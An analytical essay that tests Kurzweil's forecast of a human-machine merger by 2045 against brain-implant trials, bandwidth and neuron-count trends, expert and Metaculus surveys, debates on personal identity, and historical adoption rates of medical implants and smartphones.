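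Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that each participant should expect to commit about 24 months, and that the FDA may need another 12 to 18 months to review an application. If the first participants joined early in 2027 and everything went smoothly, approval could come in 2030. Chad Bouton, who heads another BCI company, gave Forlini a similar guess, that the FDA might clear a device in three or four years. The approval would be for a medical device that restores lost abilities.

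Synchron has raised $345 million, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), and works with Nvidia and OpenAI on software. But on November 12 the company confirmed that it had stopped enrolling people in the trial of its second-generation device because of a fault in the lead, the wire that carries signals from the stent to the implanted electronics. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that Synchron made the decision itself, said it had found no safety problem and has begun making the lead in-house.

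China is ahead of the United States in approving brain implants. In 2026 its regulator approved NEO, an implant made by Neuracle, for people with spinal cord injuries. NEO has eight electrodes that rest on the dura and controls a robotic glove that helps the user grasp objects. Another Chinese company, StairMed, began testing flexible threads inside the cortex in 2025. NEO's approval shows that a regulator will accept a brain implant with a clear medical benefit, but with eight electrodes outside the dura, NEO is even further from a high-bandwidth link than Neuralink's threads are.

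Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, so healthy people would need much stronger evidence of safety than any of these trials can provide. None of the first ten Stentrode users had a serious device-related event that caused death or lasting disability within a year. That result is compatible with a true risk as high as 26 percent, because at that risk there would still be a 5 percent chance that ten users had no such event (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand, a company would need about 3,000 users with no such event. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds the published evidence fragmented, with small and sometimes overlapping groups of patients, and doesn't treat any type of implant as generally safe.

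### Ten bits per second

Kurzweil considers bandwidth the main obstacle to a merger, so it makes sense to measure it. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For a cursor, researchers usually calculate

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / time,

where N is the number of targets on the screen. On a grid of 900 targets, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits. The website Live in the Future reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second on his first day and 8 within three months. On such a grid, 8 bits per second would mean about five correct selections every six seconds.

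In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a key a little harder while typing adds nothing. A very fast typist might produce ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Reading, memorizing digits and solving Rubik's cubes give rates of the same order of magnitude.

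The senses take in far more information. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains how Zheng and Meister get their figure. Each of the six million cones in an eye, the cells that detect color, can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second.

| What is measured | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Harrell's speech implant (rough estimate) | 5 to 15 |
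| Neuralink's first user, cursor | 8 |
| Human behavior, according to Zheng and Meister | About 10 |
| Ordinary speech, counted by words | About 13 |
| Ordinary speech, counted by sounds | About 39 |
| Retina to brain | About 10,000,000 |
| All the senses | About 1,000,000,000 |

The two figures for ordinary speech come from *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). The estimate for Harrell is based on an assumed normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, so his 56 words a minute carry a little over a third of the usual information.

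By this measure, the best implants are already close to ordinary human output. Arbaugh's reaches about four-fifths of it, but that does not mean he is four-fifths of the way to merging with a computer. The comparison suggests that, for deliberate communication, implants help mostly by restoring what a paralyzed person has lost. If 10 bits per second is close to the limit of deliberate thought, a healthy person with a perfect implant would communicate about as fast as someone who talks or types well. Jiang reports Zheng and Meister's half-joking remark that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of channels might eventually match a phone call.

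There are serious objections to the estimate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a reply by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement. Keeping one's balance while carrying a full cup takes constant fine adjustments, and most neurons in the nervous system are involved in such control. An implant might use these faster signals to operate a robotic body with great skill, but it is much less clear how it would help someone reason with an AI.

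The more important objection for a merger is that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Plans and ideas might form in the brain much faster than anyone can express them, and an implant could then let people communicate them faster. Jiang treats the speed of such unexpressed thought as an open question but doubts that it is many times faster, because the brain evolved to control muscles that work at a certain pace. This argument is plausible but indirect. To settle the matter, someone would have to show a person choosing and confirming ideas through an implant at, say, 100 bits per second.

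A user can also do a lot with a few bits if the computer receiving them has the context. Synchron has used OpenAI's models to suggest replies to messages, so a user can choose one instead of spelling it out. Choosing among four replies conveys only two bits, but the reply may be a long paragraph. AI will make this kind of help much more powerful, and for paralyzed people it could matter more than extra electrodes. But it works just as well on a phone, so it gives a healthy person little reason to get an implant.

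The 10-bit limit wouldn't apply to Kurzweil's version of merger, because the layers he wants to add to the neocortex wouldn't depend on the user sending messages. They would need to exchange signals with very large numbers of neurons, so the number of neurons a device can reach is a better measure of progress toward his version than typing speed.

### From a thousand neurons to 86 billion

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected studies from the previous five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every seven years. The number of electrodes in human implants has also doubled every six to eight years, from one or two 96-electrode arrays in BrainGate's first participants in 2004 to 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's first participant in 2024.

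The table starts from 1,000 neurons in 2026. This is generous, since the N1 would pick up only about 365 single neurons if its electrodes performed as well as BrainGate's did on average.

| Doubling time | Neurons in 2045 | Year of one million | Year of 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years (Stevenson and Kording) | 6,600 | 2096 | 2210 |
| 2 years (a much faster trend, for comparison) | 720,000 | 2046 | 2079 |
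| 8.6 months (needed for the whole brain by 2045) | 86 billion | 2033 | 2045 |

The case for a faster trend comes from microscopes, which by 2021 let researchers watch about a million neurons at once in a mouse, far more than electrodes can record. The researchers genetically altered the neurons to glow when active and viewed them through a window in the skull while the mouse's head was held still. Light scatters in brain tissue, and a human brain is much thicker than a mouse's, so the method won't transfer easily to people, especially if they need to move around.

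These dates are only a rough guide to when a merger might happen. Harrell can speak with 256 electrodes because his decoder needs only a small sample of the neurons involved in speech. Kurzweil wants to connect only the top layer of the neocortex. The whole neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, and using that number instead of the whole brain's would save fewer than three doublings. No one knows how many neurons a person would need to share with a computer to think with it. If a few thousand are enough, today's trend is fast enough and the difficulty lies in writing to them. A merger by 2045 would require a different technology from electrodes on threads if the number is many millions.

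### Routes without open surgery

Several groups are looking for such a technology, preferably one that doesn't require opening the skull. So far only Synchron's stent has let people use a device at home for years without open brain surgery, but it reaches very few neurons.

Kurzweil's nanobots would also travel through blood vessels, but only the smallest ones, the capillaries. This route has an anatomical advantage, because almost every neuron in the cortex is within a few hundredths of a millimeter of a capillary. But the robots would have to stay in place without blocking blood flow, detect spikes through the capillary wall, draw power and send data out through the skull. A robot the size of a blood cell might have room for some of the equipment this requires, but in 2024 Kurzweil described robots the size of a molecule, which would have room for hardly any of it.

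The closest published demonstration is much simpler. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices into an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices, powered by external light, stimulated nearby neurons. The result is notable because the blood-brain barrier keeps most foreign objects out. The devices did not record from neurons or communicate with one another, and the method relied on inflammation to attract the cells.

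Subsense, which Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, plans to use nanoparticles that would enter through the nose and convert signals between the brain and equipment outside the head. Kristen Kozielski and colleagues showed part of this in mice in 2021. They placed particles deep in the brain, where the particles turned a magnetic field into an electric one, and changed the animals' behavior by switching on a magnet. But they had to inject the particles rather than deliver them through the nose, and they stimulated neurons without reading their signals. Reading is harder because the electric field of a single spike is weak, and the particle's response to it would have to be detectable through the skull.

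Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs, which wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and carry the signals by ultrasound. Researchers have already used ultrasound to read brain activity in a limited way. In 2021 Sumner Norman and colleagues used it to predict which way monkeys were about to move their eyes or hands. Claire Rabut and colleagues later recorded brain activity in a man who had part of his skull replaced with a material that ultrasound can pass through. Both groups needed an opening or a window in the skull, and both measured changes in blood flow, which follow the firing of neurons by a second or more. Molecules that respond directly to neurons could be faster. One way to deliver them to the brain is gene therapy, which would avoid surgery but might be difficult to reverse.

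Injectable electronics are further along in animals. In 2015 Charles Lieber's group at Harvard rolled a soft mesh of electrodes into a syringe and injected it into the brains of mice, where it unfolded among the neurons. The group later recorded from the same cells for eight months. A surgeon still has to make a hole for the needle, but the mesh is about as flexible as brain tissue and causes less scarring than a stiff chip.

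Science Corp., a California company, is trying to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. According to NDTV, its "biohybrid" device carries a layer of living neurons that connect it to the brain. If these cells grew new connections, one device could in principle reach far more neurons than it has wires, and signals might pass both ways through ordinary synapses. But engineers would have much less control over which neurons the device reached, and they would depend on the brain to interpret the new cells' signals.

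## What neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers expect

There are far fewer expert forecasts of a merger than of AI. The largest relevant survey asked neuroscientists about whole brain emulation. Their median date was 2045 for emulating a worm with 300 neurons and 2125 for the first human emulation.

### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of two groups, conducted between August and October 2024. The first group had published research on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 of them replied (12.1 percent of those the invitation reached). The second had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3 percent). Only 230 people answered every mandatory question.

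These response rates are low, and Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $20 or $75, so people enthusiastic about emulation had no special reason to reply.

The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their behavior. Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table shows the median answers.

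| Species | Neurons | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist did not give a human emulation a 10 percent chance until 2075, 30 years after Kurzweil's date. The 2125 figure could stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137, because participants had to choose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Asking for years may also have made the dates too early. AI Impacts found that AI researchers gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities, and the neuroscientists gave only years. But they answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026, which might have led some of them to expect faster progress.

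Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median participant was 90 percent confident of a human emulation by 2200. On a separate question, the median participant gave a 62 percent chance that anyone could, even in theory, use a complete map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings of its brain cells to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The two medians may come from different people, and some participants may expect other kinds of data to help. But asking for a year also encourages people to assume that the event will happen, even when "never" is an option.

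The answers about memory are more relevant to a brain link. About 70 percent of participants agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. Most thought that reading a memory would require measuring structures about 500 nanometers across but not the atomic details of molecules, and participants disagreed about the scales in between. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics. Biologists know that three-letter units of DNA encode the parts of proteins, but nobody has found the equivalent unit for memory.

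Participants also estimated the probability that a brain preserved perfectly with chemical fixatives and extreme cold would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. The median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The engram specialists gave a median of 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for the COSYNE group, though there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

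Engineers who wanted to write a memory or idea directly into the neocortex would need the knowledge these neuroscientists say is missing, unless the brain learned to interpret the new signals itself.

### How much of a brain anyone has copied

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why an emulation has to copy the causes of behavior as well as the behavior. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. To build an emulation, researchers need to map a brain's structure, record its activity and combine both in a working model. The table summarizes the report's findings for four species.

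| Species | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain | Tens of thousands of 140,000 | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million of 70 million | Parts of the cortex |
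| Human | One cubic millimeter, less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent | About 100 with one probe | Simplified tests of computer capacity |

A wiring diagram alone has not been enough to emulate the worm C. elegans. John White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls, but it can't yet learn or navigate by chemicals and temperature as a real worm does. One reason is that the diagram omits some of the signalling between neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections. Researchers have had the diagram for four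 decades without producing an emulation, so 2045 is not an especially pessimistic forecast for emulating the worm.

The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the emulation report, and his colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from a map of one fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

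wᵢⱼ = W × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them, sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu's group chose W so that stimulating the sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. With only that one adjustable number, the model was right on 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions.

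This is an impressive result for such a simple model, but its neurons don't fire unless stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how circuits behave. Feeding and grooming are instincts that flies share, so the tests didn't show whether the model contained anything this particular fly had learned. An emulation of a person would have to pass a test of what that person had learned.

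After inflation, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The cost has halved about every five and a half years since the 1980s. At that pace, a human map would cost $1 billion in the 2090s. To reach that price by 2045, the cost would have to halve every 18 months. AI makes a faster decline plausible, because most of the cost used to come from people correcting tracing errors, and recent methods have cut key errors by a factor of ten or more.

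Recording the brain's activity is likely to remain harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can slice a dead brain and take years to image it, but they have to record from a living one. Light scatters so strongly in brain tissue that microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimeters. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. They propose studying small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules, then applying those methods to maps of larger brains. AI may be good at this prediction, but it would need examples in which researchers had recorded and mapped the same brain, and very few exist.

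Computing power, which Kurzweil calculated, is the part of the problem closest to a solution. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If the same figures held for people, simulating a human brain would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. This is between Kurzweil's 2005 estimates for matching what a brain does (10¹⁶) and for copying a particular person (10¹⁹). The model would fit in the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and AI companies already operate larger clusters than that. Human neurons have more connections than mouse neurons, so the true requirement is probably higher, and the chips would also have to exchange data quickly enough.

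Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by the report's estimate. A field this small could speed up considerably if governments or AI companies invested in it, or if AI systems took over much of the research. That is a reason not to treat 2125 as a firm date, though more researchers would still face the problem that brain tissue is opaque.

### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

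Forecasters on Metaculus expect a human brain to be emulated about 50 years sooner than the neuroscientists do. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 173 people on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. The range ran from January 2042 to 2207, so 2045 was near its start.

Metaculus forecasters don't expect brain emulation to come before human-level AI or soon after it. On *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 people put the chance at 1 percent. On *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 forecasters also put it at 1 percent. They do expect other large changes in that period, and on a related question they gave a 65 percent chance that radical life extension would be widely available within the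 same five years.

Metaculus users also predicted how many people would be uploaded if emulation arrived by 2100. The median of 52 forecasts for the busiest five-year period was about 94,000 people, with a range from 649 to 17 million. Even 17 million people would be a small fraction of humanity, so emulation could succeed in the laboratory and still fall far short of the general transformation that Kurzweil describes.

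Metaculus's forecast for consumer implants is much earlier. In September 2025, the median forecast of 86 people on a 2020 question was that the FDA would let Neuralink sell implants to the general public in October 2034. In November the median was February 2034, with a range from August 2029 to January 2042, according to a list of related forecasts beside a question by Jgalt (2022). On the same list, the median forecast for Elon Musk getting an implant was August 2036.

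The 2034 date looks early. If the FDA approves Neuralink's implant for paralyzed people in 2030, the company would have about four years to show that the benefit to healthy people justifies brain surgery. A consumer device could also satisfy the question without being a merger. For example, an implant could let healthy people play video games by thought without sending any information into the brain.

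### The Pentagon's cyborg study

The US Defense Department has considered a merger in the strict sense, a two-way link in healthy people. *Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel, Walper and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long study of machines that could enhance soldiers from inside the body. The study group ranked nine abilities, such as strength, sight and memory, by how much enhancing them would matter in battle, then used the ranking to develop four scenarios: artificial eyes, enhanced hearing, muscles controlled by pulses of light, and a direct brain link that sends data both ways. The group judged all four technically feasible by 2050 or earlier.

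Panels of specialists from government, universities and industry then spent several months considering the legal, ethical and military consequences. At a final workshop, 50 experts heard the predictions, gave anonymous feedback and voted on statements about the technology's future.

Emanuel and colleagues expect special forces, pilots and drone operators to be using neural implants by 2030. By 2050 they expect much wider military use, with soldiers controlling weapons, receiving data from sensors and communicating from brain to brain through machines. They think healthcare and consumer demand will drive the technology, and that enhanced people will enter the general population faster after 2050.

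These predictions come from informed people, but they are weak evidence for a date because the study attaches no probabilities to them and deliberately leaves out how scientists and engineers would develop the technology. The panels mostly discussed what would follow if it worked. The 2030 forecast was also far from being met in late 2026, when Neuralink and Synchron were still testing their implants only in people with medical needs, not in healthy pilots.

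Japan collects expert forecasts more systematically. The government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, in which experts answer the same questions in successive rounds and can revise their answers. For the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy's (NISTEP) *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019), about 5,300 experts assessed the importance and likely realization of 702 developments. For the next survey, NISTEP (2024) scheduled a second round a few weeks after the first, open only to people who had already answered.

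This method would suit the merger forecast because it can divide a large question into parts, so nobody would have to guess at the whole sequence of advances. Surgeons could estimate when an implant will be safe enough for healthy people, and neuroscientists could estimate when anyone will be able to write complex information into the cortex. But rounds of voting can produce false agreement if people move toward the average only because it is the average.

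The studies of emulation and cyborg soldiers leave out much of the expertise that a survey on human-machine merger would need. The neuroscientists study memory and neural circuits, and few are likely to build implants. Neurosurgeons, device engineers and regulators know more about what would be safe, but none of the studies reports their views separately. Only *Cyborg Soldier 2050* comes close to supporting Kurzweil's date of 2045, but it gives a slightly later year and no odds, and it puts military use before public use. The dates for human emulation are later still, but they aren't strong evidence against a merger by 2045, which doesn't depend on emulation.

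### Would the merged person be the same person?

Even if engineers built everything Kurzweil describes, people might still disagree about whether anyone had merged with a machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 1,000 academic philosophers answered a question about whether a person survives mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the person's brain. About 54 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies, 27.5 percent thought the person survives, and the rest gave other answers. The organizers asked a random sixth of participants this question and let the others choose whether to answer it, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

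The argument for survival is that a mind is a pattern of information processing, which can move to a new medium as a text can move from paper to a screen. One objection is that a computer could run the pattern while the original person was still alive. Two people would then have the same memories, and killing the original would not turn the copy into that person. Philosophers were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 35 percent choosing survival and 40 percent death, so some of them may object to replacing a living brain with a computer, and not just to copying.

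Merger raises different problems from uploading, because a brain link leaves the original brain in place. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that enhancement could still be fatal. In a passage from the magazine Nautilus that Fortune quotes, she writes that replacing parts of the brain with microchips might end consciousness. Even if consciousness continues, she writes, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and people might end their lives this way without knowing it.

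People change enormously between the ages of five and fifty and survive, so a large change does not by itself end a person. About 44 percent of philosophers in the survey favored the psychological view of identity, on which people persist through overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. A brain link that added new abilities slowly could preserve that continuity. About 19 percent favored a biological view, on which a person is a living organism. On that view, someone with a brain link survives for as long as the body does, but an upload would not be the same person. On either view, a gradual merger is therefore easier to survive than an upload.

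Schneider's argument is stronger against the merger that Kurzweil predicts, which would be fast and extensive. If the original brain did no more than a thousandth of the thinking, as his forecast implies, it would be unclear why the thinking should still count as that person's. Asking the enhanced person wouldn't help, because anyone with the original person's memories would sincerely claim to be that person, whether or not it was true.

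Kurzweil answers in the same Fortune article that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". That may be a good reason to call the enhanced being human, but it doesn't show that the being is the same person who agreed to the procedure. If it is a different person, the technology has replaced someone instead of merging with them, and a forecast about what "we" will become is wrong even if every device works.

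The philosophers' survey is also relevant to the claim that people merged with machines when they began to rely on phones. About 51 percent accepted or leaned toward the "extended mind", the idea that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind, while 37 percent rejected it. This gives the claim more philosophical support than it might seem to have. But the idea also applies to a paper notebook that someone relies on for memory, so on this view people were extending their minds long before computers, and 2045 has no special significance.

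## From the first implant users to a large share of people

Even an excellent brain link wouldn't make Kurzweil's forecast true unless a large share of people used it. Ten percent is a modest reading of "a large share". The world will probably have about 9.4 billion people in 2045, so ten percent means about 940 million users.

### Twenty-four doublings

Neuralink and Synchron together had 41 users in November 2026, by Forlini's count. That number has to double log₂(940,000,000/41) ≈ 24.5 times to reach 940 million. To get there in the 228 months between the end of 2026 and the end of 2045, it has to double about every nine months.

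The starting number matters less than one might expect. Peel, Bott and Cookson report in *تدفق الاستثمارات على شريحة «قراءة الأفكار»*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article, that fewer than 200 people worldwide have had a BCI implanted. Growth from 200 would still take 22 doublings, or one every ten months. A stricter count would start from zero, because no healthy person yet has a two-way link to think with.

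Neuralink seems to be growing fast enough, but its growth may have slowed in 2026. Forlini reports that it has gone from seven users to 26 since last year, which would be a doubling about every six months if it took 12 months. But according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run tally, the seventh user got an implant in June 2025 and the eighth in July. The growth therefore took 16 or 17 months, and the number doubled about every nine months. Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. Tesla Mag, a French site, reports that Neuralink had 21 participants on January 28, 2026, and Engadget quotes the company's figure of more than 30 on November 25. If the true number was close to 30, growth in 2026 had slowed to a doubling every 19 months.

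Starting from 30 users, Neuralink would have more than a billion users by the end of 2045 if the number doubled every nine months, and a little over 100,000 if it doubled every 19 months. Both rates come from the company within a year and a half.

With so few users, a single decision can change the growth rate. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes a British trial that began implanting people in October 2025. By ElonX's count, those seven people made up almost half of Neuralink's new users that year. The number of users is also a poor measure of demand, since regulators and trial protocols limit how many people can join. The Debrief's *Neuralink Set to Launch ‘High-Volume’ Brain Implant Production as Competitors Weigh In* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people are on the company's waiting list. Neuralink could grow quickly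 for years by serving only that list, without finding out whether healthy people want an implant.

### How earlier technologies spread

Older technologies are a better guide to how fast people adopt implants.

| Technology | Reach | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | 1 million users | 61 years (1961–2022) |
| Deep brain stimulation | About 230,000 implants | 38 years (1987–2025) |
| Laser eye surgery | About 1.5 million procedures a year in the US at its peak | About a decade of rapid growth |
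| Smartphones | 1 billion users | 16 years (1996–2012) |
| Brain link, for 10 percent of people | 940 million users | 19 years (2026–2045) |

Surgeons in Los Angeles placed the first cochlear implant in 1961, according to *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research*. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022) calls the device the most successful neural prosthesis so far. The number of users doubled about 20 times to reach a million, on average once every three years. *Patient preferences for Remote cochlear implant management* cites forecasts that the market will grow by 6 to 9 percent a year. If the number of users grew by 9 percent a year, it would reach about seven million in 2045.

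Most people who could benefit from a cochlear implant don't have one. D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake*, calculate that 2.5 percent of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one in 2019. In most rich countries the share was 20 percent or less. These figures are rough and come partly from internet searches, and D'Haese works for a company that makes the implants. But other studies also find low uptake. *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* estimates that fewer than 6 percent of Americans who could benefit had an implant, nearly three decades after the FDA approved the first multichannel model in 1985.

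Cost is only part of the reason for low uptake. D'Haese and colleagues cite a comparison of six developed countries in which fewer than 10 percent of eligible adults had an implant, whether insurers or the government paid. Some areas with low uptake have no waiting list. The obstacles include fear of surgery and doctors who don't know which patients to refer. About 75 percent of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, which require no operation.

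Children are the exception, since nearly all eligible children in some countries receive a cochlear implant. A health system can therefore provide an implant to almost everyone who needs it when the benefit is clear and doctors identify candidates early. This is encouraging for medical BCIs but less relevant to healthy adults, who would have to seek out an operation that no doctor had recommended.

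Deep brain stimulation is a closer comparison because it requires surgery inside the skull. The totals in the table are approximate because they come from Live in the Future's *Neuralink Just Deleted Brain Surgery's Most Delicate Step*, an unsigned analysis that wrongly states that Paradromics has never implanted a device in a person. It gives about 6,800 procedures a year in the United States, at 283 centers. Around ten million people worldwide have Parkinson's disease, the best-known reason for the treatment. Even if every implant had gone to a different person with Parkinson's, the treatment would have reached only about 2 percent of them, though many patients are not suitable for surgery.

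Laser eye surgery shows that people will pay for an operation they could do without. According to Live in the Future, US volume rose 15-fold within a decade as a laser took over the hardest manual step, and the price fell from about $5,000 an eye to between $1,000 and $2,000. That laser probably doesn't explain all of the growth, since the surgery was already popular before it came into wide use. The operation takes minutes, stays outside the skull and replaces glasses, which people find annoying. Even at 1.5 million procedures a year, 940 million would take more than 600 years.

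Only smartphones have spread as fast as Kurzweil's forecast requires. Buyers could take one home the same day and return it if they didn't like it. Billions of people already wanted to make calls, and each new app made the phone more useful. A brain link could spread similarly only if using one were almost as easy and reversible as buying a phone.

### Neuralink's production targets

Neuralink has made its own forecasts of how many people it will implant. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials*, in Becker's Spine Review, gives the plan from 2023. Choudhury of Reuters summarizes a later plan, from investor documents that Bloomberg saw in 2025.

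| Year | 2023 plan | 2025 plan | Actual new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | | 3 |
| 2025 | 27 | | 16 |
| 2026 | 79 | | At least 11 by November 25 |
| 2027 | 499 | | |
| 2029 | | 2,000 | |
| 2030 | 22,204 | 10,000 | |
| 2031 | | 20,000 | |

Neuralink has fallen short of its 2023 plan every year so far, and its later plan cut the target for 2030 by more than half. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that Musk had set a separate target of 20 to 30 more implants that year, but Neuralink had added only about a dozen users by late November. Musk then announced "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief that she took this to mean hundreds of implants a year, moving toward the low thousands.

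Musk's public forecasts are far higher than his company's plans. PC Gamer's *In 2024 Elon Musk predicted …* quotes his guess that more than a million people would be "augmented" by 2030. The investor documents show 12,000 operations planned for 2029 and 2030 combined. He also forecasts hundreds of millions of users within a couple of decades, which is similar in size to the 940 million this test requires.

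Suppose Neuralink reaches its target of 20,000 operations in 2031. To reach 940 million users by the end of 2045, it would have to slightly more than double its operations every year for 14 years, performing about 480 million in 2045 alone. At a constant 20,000 a year, it would add about 300,000 users by then, which would be a great success for a paralysis treatment.

### Surgeons and robots

Surgery could not expand that quickly with today's methods. If companies had ten years to reach 940 million people, surgeons would have to perform 94 million operations a year. In the United States, ten percent of the population in 2045 will be about 36 million people, so about 3,800 board-certified neurosurgeons would have to perform 3.6 million operations a year. Each would have to implant about 950 people a year, or nearly four every working day, leaving no time to treat tumors or head injuries.

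Live in the Future assumes a more realistic workload of 30 implants a year for each neurosurgeon. At that rate, American neurosurgeons would need more than 300 years to give implants to 36 million people. Only about 240 doctors begin training in the specialty each year, and nearly half of current neurosurgeons are over 55.

Robots could remove much of this limit. Neuralink's robot already inserts the threads, and leaving the dura in place spares surgeons one of the most delicate manual steps. A robot that completed three or four operations a day, 250 days a year, would perform 750 to 1,000 a year, and the world would need roughly 94,000 to 125,000 such robots. Manufacturers could plausibly build that many in a decade if there were buyers. But someone would still have to examine each patient, supervise the robot and treat any bleeding in the brain, and regulators have not yet approved an operation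 in which a robot does nearly everything.

Synchron's device is implanted through a vein, so a different group of doctors would do the procedure. Live in the Future counts about 5,000 interventional cardiologists in the United States who might learn it. Each would have to perform about 720 procedures a year, which is a heavy load but imaginable, because positioning the device takes about 20 minutes. However, Synchron's implant reads far too little of the brain for a merger.

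A method that requires no procedure would make these calculations irrelevant. Subsense hopes to offer one with inhaled nanoparticles controlled by a headset. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice. The headset it displayed in September was a non-working mock-up. Subsense plans to offer a medical product before a consumer one, so it would still need human trials.

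### Approval, replacement and cost

Companies will probably start with patients, which delays access for healthy people. If the FDA approved Neuralink's implant for paralyzed people in 2030, a trial in healthy volunteers might begin in 2031 and take two years to enroll. The wait after that would depend on how much follow-up the FDA wanted. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) describes a main study of about 18 months within a trial that lasts about six years. With 18 months of follow-up and a year for review, approval for healthy people could come in 2035. With six years of follow-up, it would come in 2040, leaving about five years to reach 940 million people by 2045, or 188 million a year.

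Regulators can also stop a product after approving it. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the implant company Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief that the FDA once barred a large manufacturer from selling any pacemakers because of problems with the leads. If an implant company expanded quickly, a fault that appeared only after several years could affect millions of people.

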